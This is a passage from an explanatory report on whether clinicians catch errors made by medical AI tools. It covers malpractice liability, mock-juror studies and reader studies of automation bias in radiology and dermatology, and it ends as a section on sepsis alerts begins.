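In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published broader voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements:

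- policies and a governance structure for AI;
- patient privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care;
- data security;
- continuing quality monitoring;
- voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- education and training for staff.

The guidance recommends monitoring a tool more closely the nearer it is to decisions about patients. This gives the hospital part of the checking, but none of the seven elements measures how often clinicians catch the AI's errors. The guidance has no direct legal force, though a patient's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

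### How malpractice law judges the doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and caused an injury by doing so. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and it does not depend on whether the AI was right. The table applies the reasoning in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) to cases in which the patient is harmed.

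| The AI recommended | Doctor followed the advice, which was wrong | Doctor rejected the advice, which was right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable, having given standard care | Probably liable, having departed from standard care |
| Unusual care | Probably liable, having departed from standard care | Probably not liable, having given standard care |

If software recommends several times the usual dose of a cancer drug, a doctor who gives that dose and harms the patient risks liability. A doctor who gives the usual dose would probably not be liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient's life. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done without it. Courts have decided few cases on clinical AI, and doctors' liability could change if following a particular tool becomes normal practice.

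Lawsuits over scan readings are different because the usual question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality. If the software marked it, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how lay people judge such cases in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). A representative sample of 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended a drug dose. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario.

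When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, contrary to the bottom row of the table above. Participants seem to have given weight to both standard care and agreement with the AI.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned 1,334 adults to versions of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The figures show the percentage who sided with the patient.

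| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who rejected a correct AI flag fared worse than those who missed the same abnormality when the AI missed it too, by about 23 points in the bleed case and 15 in the cancer case. They also fared worse than radiologists who had no AI. Telling participants the software's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case, but in the cancer case the effects were small enough to be due to chance.

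These results suggest that a radiologist who dismisses a flag takes a legal risk if the flag turns out to be right, while agreeing with software that misses something adds little or no risk. That gives radiologists a reason to act on doubtful flags and to relax when the software finds nothing, which makes errors of omission more likely. In both experiments, participants read short written cases alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

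### Who should answer for the error?

Critics argue that oversight duties move blame to the person with the least control. Elish, who with Hwang coined "liability sponge", also calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb a crash. If a radiologist agrees with an AI that a scan is clear and misses a bleed, the radiologist is the obvious defendant, even though the company set the threshold for flagging, the hospital chose the tool, and a manager decided how many scans the radiologist would read that day. Under the learned intermediary rule, which many states apply to drugs and devices, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

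Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the oversight such policies assign them, and that requiring it makes flawed software look safe enough to use.

The argument for holding doctors responsible is that someone identifiable has to answer to the patient. A patient can't sue software or have its licence revoked, and if the doctor, hospital and company all share responsibility, each can blame the others. A doctor can also explain the decision and correct it. April 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors responsible for how they use AI.

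The reply is convincing about the need to name a professional, but less so about who should be liable. California requires an insurer to name the professional behind a denial so that the requesting doctor can call and contest it, and this requirement can work without making that professional liable for faults in the insurer's software. Illinois, by contrast, makes the therapist fully responsible for the system's outputs, including errors that a careful reader could not have spotted.

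Utah's agreement puts more of the burden on the company. Patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard, according to Becker's. The state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This does more than the Illinois law to place liability on whoever controls the decision. But in the later phases, the doctor named on a prescription may never have seen the request. The agreement also requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

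## Do radiologists catch AI errors?

Radiologists can check AI output against the original image. To measure how well they do this, researchers have shown them incorrect AI results and counted how many the radiologists accepted.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious, 3 means a finding is probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean it may be cancer and normally needs a biopsy.

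The suggestions were staged so that the suggested category was correct for each of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The figures on experience below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

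| Group | Readers | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct category in an average of between five and six of the 12 cases, and the least experienced did so in between two and three. These figures may understate how often the radiologists rejected the advice, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but chose another wrong one was also counted as failing.

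The least experienced group was also the most easily swayed towards a category that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Their median rating was nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two for their own skill.

The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. It had no session without AI, so the 82.3% and 45.5% accuracy figures come from different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with themselves. That rules out differences between readers, but not between mammograms.

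The AI's 30% error rate is also much higher than a hospital would tolerate. Radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have become more careful, in which case they would catch fewer errors from a better system. Romeo and Conti's review, which links accuracy to trust, also suggests this. But the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. It's therefore hard to say which way the result is biased. The most experienced group also had only five members.

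### Wrong results on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, including one session without AI. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

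In the last three sessions, the researchers added made-up AI results. They marked four X-rays with cancer as "normal" and eight without it as "abnormal", and labelled the other 78 correctly. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI results would not be saved. In the other two they said the results would be saved, and in one of these a box also marked the suspicious area on each "abnormal" X-ray. One radiologist guessed that the study was about the radiologists' behaviour, so the analysis covers the other five.

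| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unnecessary CT scans when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The missed cancers in the first column are more worrying than the false alarms. Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers, but when the AI wrongly labelled them "normal", they missed them between a fifth and a third of the time. The eight X-rays with false alarms already looked doubtful, since the radiologists wanted a CT scan about half the time even without AI. The AI's wrong label led them to want one in most of the remaining cases.

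Telling radiologists that the AI result would be saved made them a little more likely to follow it. Their rate of unnecessary scans was 5.5 percentage points higher than when they thought the result would not be saved. The 6.3-point difference in missed cancers could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with the AI when the disagreement is on record. The mock-juror results suggest this reluctance is sensible. The experiment could not reproduce a real lawsuit, so the effect may be larger in practice.

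In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposes a common remedy, which is to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. A saved AI result does increase accountability, but mostly for disagreeing with the software.

The boxes seemed to help radiologists find cancers that the AI had missed, although the AI drew no box on those X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the ones without a box. A simpler possible explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

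All of these percentages come from few readings. Five radiologists each read the four cancers that the AI wrongly cleared, which gives 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. But the study compared the same radiologists on the same X-rays, so it is better evidence that the wrong advice caused the errors than the mammogram study is. The AI's overall error rate, 12 in 90, was also fairly realistic.

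Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which older software had a similar effect. The software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious spots on mammograms. When it missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of a separate group who read without it.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) used a real algorithm that made its own mistakes. In the study, 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They read some with the algorithm's estimate of how likely each condition was, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers judged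 the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by this standard. But seeing its estimates did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. They did take the AI into account, since the gap between their estimates and the algorithm's shrank by 18.3% when they could see it. Seeing the AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it gave a middling probability, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

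To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists revise an estimate. It uses odds, the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also uses the AI's likelihood ratio, how many times more common that AI output is in patients with the condition than in those without it.

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × log odds before + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio

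An ideal reasoner would give their own reading and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, counting only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Two hypothetical patients illustrate these mistakes, with the 0.88 rounded up to 1 for simplicity. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist estimates the first patient's chance of having it at 20%, and the AI's estimate is 90%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 81. According to the formula, the radiologist would move to 44%. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to the radiologist, the correct estimate would be 95%.

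The radiologist notices a faint shadow on the second patient's scan, judges it harmless, and puts the patient's chance at 5%. The AI's estimate is 30% because of the same shadow. This gives the radiologist no new information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 5%, but it rises to 7%. In the researchers' model, the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Neglect alone would never make a radiologist worse off, because each revision would still go in the right direction.

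The experiment addresses some of the objections to reader studies. Offering a randomly chosen group of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the scans for patient care. The main weakness is that the experiment measured accuracy by agreement with five experts, which is not proof of disease. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and the main results cover only two broad types of finding.

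Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's output with their own reading, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both together. This is awkward for regulators, because most of the radiology AI devices they have authorised are meant for a radiologist to use alongside their own reading.

### Which radiologists benefit

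Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reanalysed data from 140 radiologists in the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over 15 findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, while their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

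Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI and skill did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists appeared to gain more only when the same cases were used to measure both skill and improvement. That pattern is a statistical illusion, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better on them next time, with or without help.

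This could be consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects radiologists from AI errors. They looked at what happens when the AI is wrong, while Yu and colleagues looked at the net effect of right and wrong output. An experienced radiologist could resist more bad advice but also ignore more good advice, so the two effects cancel out.

The size of the AI's error mattered much more than which radiologist was reading. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts', it improved the radiologists' estimates by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it made them worse by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings were in the second group, compared with more than 176,000 in the first, so the large losses barely affect the average. Yu and colleagues infer that radiologists struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

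### Experiments since 2025

Later reader studies have found the same effect, though its size varies a lot. In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries that can look like an aneurysm, a bulge that may burst. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 such readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

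*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports smaller losses. Readers of X-rays, some of them students, gave an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's decision and a heat map. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among the students. Answering first may have limited the losses.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainee radiologists who changed a mammogram's category after seeing AI output said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A radiologist who becomes more confident without looking again gains nothing from the software and may stop looking sooner the next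 time.

Eye tracking could show whether this happens. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, ran a pilot study with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. They set the AI's boxes to 80% sensitivity and specificity, so about 24 of the abnormal X-rays would have had no box. Those are the right cases to study, but three radiologists are too few to estimate how much AI changes the way radiologists search.

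### Draft reports in routine practice

Studies of routine care usually report only averages. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists worked from an AI-written draft during patient care. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who evaluated the reports found no change in clinical accuracy or text quality.

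That result is reassuring about the finished reports, but it does not show what share of AI errors the radiologists caught. They may have corrected many bad drafts, or the drafts may have been about as good as what they would have written themselves. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, offers some support for the second explanation. It describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI-written reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The reviewers judged that a finding was missing in 18.5% of their evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of their evaluations of radiologists' reports.

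If drafts have faults that often, radiologists who use them meet wrong output every day.

### When radiologists reject correct findings

Some radiologists make the opposite mistake and give the AI's output too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The best evidence for it is Agarwal's experiment, in which most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

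Radiologists may also be more sceptical of AI than of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compares how second readers of mammograms responded to a first opinion from AI and to one from a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Second readers also dismissed a small number of the AI's correct findings. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI produced more false alarms.

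The same radiologist can show both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it. For example, they might dismiss a correct flag because they feel sure of their own reading, then accept a wrong one on a scan they find difficult.

### How large is the effect?

The most useful figures come from studies that measured what readers did without AI on the same cases.

| Study and type of AI error | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI output | Loss in points |
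|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi, missed cancers on mammograms | 46% | 21% | 25 |
| Bernstein, missed cancers on chest X-rays | 97% | 67–79% | 18–30 |
| Bernstein, false alarms on chest X-rays | 49% | 14–20% | 29–35 |
| Aneurysm study, false alarms, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% | 40 |
| Aneurysm study, false alarms, moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% | 13 |
| Aneurysm study, false alarms, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% | 0 |

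These results and the 2025 X-ray study's loss of about 5 points suggest that a typical reader loses roughly 5 to 35 points on cases the AI gets wrong. Most of the staged experiments fall in the upper half of that range. Dratsch's 37-point drop among very experienced radiologists is best treated as an upper estimate, since it may partly reflect harder mammograms. Experience probably reduces the loss, but the aneurysm study's finding of no loss among experts comes from only 30 readings.

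The effect on patients also depends on how often each type of AI error occurs. Bernstein and colleagues cite 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity as typical for AI on chest X-rays. If 10 of 1,000 patients had lung cancer, the AI would wrongly clear about one of them and raise about 109 false alarms. If AI errors misled radiologists as often as in Bernstein's experiment, radiologists would miss one extra cancer because of a wrong "normal" in roughly every 2,500 to 4,300 X-rays, and would order about 30 unnecessary CT scans in every 1,000. The AI's correct flags would help them find other cancers, so the net effect could still be positive.

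These numbers are rough. At realistic rates of disease, radiologists would get plenty of practice dismissing false alarms but almost none noticing cancers that the AI missed. They could therefore catch a smaller share of those cancers in practice than in the experiments. A department would also struggle to see the problem in its own results, since months might pass before a single extra cancer was missed.

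## Do clinicians catch AI errors when diagnosing skin disease?

Patients usually show a rash or a changing mole to a primary care doctor before they see a dermatologist. A doctor checking an AI tool's opinion can look at the same skin the software analysed. But primary care doctors are much worse than dermatologists at recognising skin disease, so the reliability of the check depends heavily on who makes it.

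### Advice that favours the wrong diagnosis

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 participants from 41 countries. Just over half were dermatologists, a quarter were dermatologists in training, and about one in eight was a general practitioner. They chose one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles, for magnified images of pigmented spots. They first answered unaided, then saw one kind of support and could change their answer.

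The most useful AI support was a list of the AI's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, which raised the share of correct answers from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single estimate of the chance that the spot was malignant did not help, probably because it gives little information about which of the seven diagnoses is right. Similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. Readers spent 16.5 seconds on those images, versus about 5 seconds on the probabilities, and opened fewer of them as they went on.

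The least experienced readers gained the most from the AI's advice. They changed their diagnosis 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained only when they were unsure, which the researchers inferred from their response times. The least experienced readers tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident.

In a second experiment with 155 readers, the researchers altered the AI's output on some images so that it favoured a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The median reader's accuracy rose 9.5 points with the unaltered advice and fell 6.3 points with the altered advice. The altered advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, including among experts.

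That loss is near the bottom of the 5 to 35 points seen in radiology. Answering first may have protected the readers, as it may have in the 2025 X-ray study. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to reject, because a random wrong diagnosis will sometimes look absurd, whereas real software is more likely to confuse a melanoma with a mole that resembles one. Confident errors were probably the hardest to catch, because readers switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI rated it as much more probable than theirs.

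In Tschandl and colleagues' study, pooling many readers' opinions with the AI's probabilities reached 81.0%, which supports their conclusion that people and AI together do better than either alone. But a single reader with AI support got 77.0%, about the same as the AI's own 77.7%. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer model, PanDerm, on images from the same public collection. With the model's help, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80%, while the model alone scored 81%. On average, then, the clinicians did not improve on the AI's answers, so they must have introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

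### Dermatologists and primary care doctors

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors on photographs of inflamed-looking skin. The diseases included eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. For each photograph, doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses and then saw one suggestion from the AI. They could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first, and then they learned the correct diagnosis.

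The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two versions of the AI. One was a real model that was right on 47% of the images. For the other, they replaced 65% of the same model's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%. They did not plant any errors, although when the model answered "other", the website suggested a less common disease at random.

With the real model, dermatologists' first-choice accuracy on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36%, and primary care doctors' rose from 13% to 22%. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell by 1.2 points in each group, a change small enough to be due to chance.

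These losses look small partly because the doctors had few correct answers to lose. If primary care doctors were right on 13% of the images the AI got wrong, a loss of 1.2 points would be about one in eleven of their correct diagnoses. Doctors were also more likely to follow wrong advice when none of their own diagnoses was right. In those cases, dermatologists ranked a wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary care doctors 14% of the time.

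Doctors took the AI's advice more readily when it had been more accurate. The two versions made the same suggestion on 236 of the images, so any difference in how doctors responded to those suggestions must come from what they had seen on other images. Primary care doctors changed their list in 54% of these cases with the weaker version and 61% with the more accurate one. Dermatologists did so in 40% and 47%. An accurate tool's rare mistakes may therefore be the hardest to catch.

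Doctors were also 9 percentage points less likely to put the AI's diagnosis first when the button for doing so was at the bottom of the list of options instead of the top.

### Accuracy on darker skin

Without AI, the doctors in this experiment were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting a case as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. Some diseases look different on darker skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary care doctors and a third of the dermatologists said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients.

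The real model was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the main diseases, but its suggestions widened the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, so they are less able to judge the model's suggestions there.

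This matters for regulators because a company could test its software without human users, find no difference between skin tones, and still sell a product that widens the gap in practice. The result does not hold for every user and task, though. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also used models built to perform evenly across skin tones, but their AI roughly halved the gap among members of the public, who only had to tell melanomas from moles.

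### Studies with language models

In the same research, 153 primary care doctors each diagnosed 12 photographs with help from an AI image classifier that was right on about 79% of them. Some of the doctors also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The AI raised the doctors' first-choice accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even with a convincing explanation. Among the 623 members of the public, accuracy fell by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong and they saw GPT-4V's explanations.

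| Study | Readers | Overall change with AI (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl | Clinicians, from beginners to experts | +9.5 (median) | −6.3 (median) |
| Groh, real model | Dermatologists | +9 | −1.2 |
| Groh, real model | Primary care doctors | +9 | −1.2 |
| Xu | Primary care doctors | +21.5 | No fall reported |
| Xu, with GPT-4V explanations | Members of the public | +7.7 | −21.1 |

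The last two rows may overstate the doctors' resistance to wrong advice. The public chose between two options and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so wrong advice could change far more of their correct answers. The 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors are a fairer comparison, and they followed wrong advice more often than the doctors did.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned doctors and members of the public either to make their own diagnosis first or to see the AI's first. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its answer first. This supports the idea that answering first kept the losses small in the other experiments. Clinics could ask doctors to do the same, although a busy doctor may not want to write down a diagnosis before opening the software.

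Other recent studies test language models without any clinicians. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and Gemini was more accurate. Boostani and colleagues (2026) tested several models on psoriasis and suggested that primary care doctors might use them where dermatologists are scarce. These results may help in choosing a model, but they don't show whether a primary care doctor would notice when a model misses a cancer.

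### Why primary care matters

Primary care has the most to gain from these tools. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, while expert dermatologists' rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%. Generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points, so they gave more false alarms. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary care doctors with the more accurate version of the AI outperformed dermatologists without it by four points.

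But the gain comes largely from following the software. A doctor who is right 13% of the time has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. Rejecting a bad suggestion may not help the patient much, because the doctor's own diagnosis is usually wrong too. A dermatologist who rejects one is more likely to have the right diagnosis.

A primary care doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis can still refer the patient. This protects the patient unless the doctor decides against referral because of a wrong "benign" result from the AI.

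### DermaSensor

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. Two earlier AI devices for melanoma, MelaFind and Nevisense, were only for dermatologists, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*.

DermaSensor measures how a spot scatters light instead of using photographs. It takes five recordings and displays either "Investigate Further", meaning the doctor should refer the patient, or "Monitor". The label in the FDA's decision summary limits its use to helping doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over. According to DermaSensor's page, doctors should use it only on lesions they already find suspicious, and not as a screening tool or the sole basis for a diagnosis.

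Under the label, the doctor therefore picks out the suspicious spots and weighs the device's result against everything else, including how the spot looks. The device cannot help with a melanoma that the doctor takes for a harmless mole. The doctor can re-examine a spot but has no practical way to check the light measurements, so reviewing the result amounts to comparing it with the doctor's own judgment.

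The pivotal study covered 1,579 biopsied lesions from 22 primary care centres. In the published results, the device flagged 95.5% of the 224 cancers but cleared only 20.7% of the benign lesions. About one in six "Investigate Further" results was a cancer. A dermatologist will catch most of the false alarms, but the patient needs an appointment and perhaps a biopsy. The "Monitor" results are more worrying, since about one in 29 was a cancer. To catch that error, a doctor who already found the spot suspicious has to remain suspicious despite the device's result.

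Evidence on darker skin is limited. OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection* gives a sensitivity of 96% for the three lighter skin types on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale and 92% for the three darker ones. The 92% is based on about 50 cancers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary on AI in dermatology, notes that the FDA pointed out the limited data and advised caution.

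### What a photograph leaves out

Most of these experiments gave the doctor one image and asked for a diagnosis. In a clinic, doctors can feel whether a lump is firm or a patch is rough, and can compare a mole with the patient's others. They can also ask how long it has been there, whether it has changed and whether anyone in the family has had melanoma. Dermatologists in the experiment by Groh and colleagues included the right disease among their three diagnoses only 38% of the time, which suggests that having only a photograph made diagnosis much harder.

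Doctors would also use this missing information to catch AI errors, since the software has not seen it. The experiments may therefore understate how often clinicians catch errors in person. But the participants were not under the time pressure of a full waiting room, which may have made errors easier to catch.

The experiments also score the diagnosis, but the decision that matters is often whether to take a biopsy. A dermatologist who wrongly calls a melanoma benign but still removes it has protected the patient. When Groh and colleagues asked doctors about this, dermatologists said they would biopsy in 28% of cases. Primary care doctors said they would biopsy in only 7%, but would refer the patient to a dermatologist in 28%. Both groups said they would biopsy cutaneous T-cell lymphoma less often on dark skin than on light skin, so a biopsy would be less likely to catch a missed diagnosis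 in patients with dark skin.

AI can make doctors more or less likely to biopsy or remove a spot. In a survey cited in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a spot they thought benign if the AI called it malignant. If the AI called a spot benign that they thought malignant, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. That would be sensible, but the survey recorded only what they said they would do. When Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors their own past cases again, without telling them, AI advice led them to switch from removing to monitoring in 7 of 45 benign lesions. It did not lead to more such switches among the cancers, though 11 doctors are too few to rule out the risk.

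Experiments also overrepresent cancer. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), melanomas make up 30–50% of the images in most test sets but 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess. When a disease is rarer, a larger share of a tool's flags are false, so a doctor who learned to trust them in an experiment would trust them too much in practice.

There is little evidence from clinics, and it concerns the software's accuracy more than whether clinicians catch its errors. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that reached a hospital's specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but the diagnosis it gave the dermatologist matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. Some of the mismatch was deliberate, because the software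 may label a spot melanoma when it estimates only a 5% chance, to avoid missing one. The dermatologist sees the label but not the probability, so one who trusted the label could remove a harmless mole.

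## What do clinicians do with sepsis alerts?

Sepsis is organ damage that develops when the body reacts abnormally to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and often intravenous fluids, and each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other illnesses. Doctors who wait until the diagnosis is clear may treat too late, but treating every suspicious case will give many patients antibiotics they don't need.

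A sepsis alert is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray because no scan or single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, and even the time of onset is uncertain. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. To apply it to hospital records, they usually treat orders for cultures and antibiotics as the sign that someone suspected an infection, so whether and when a patient counts as having sepsis depends partly on what clinicians did. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 onset hours in advance and still alert the doctor too late.

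### The Epic Sepsis Model

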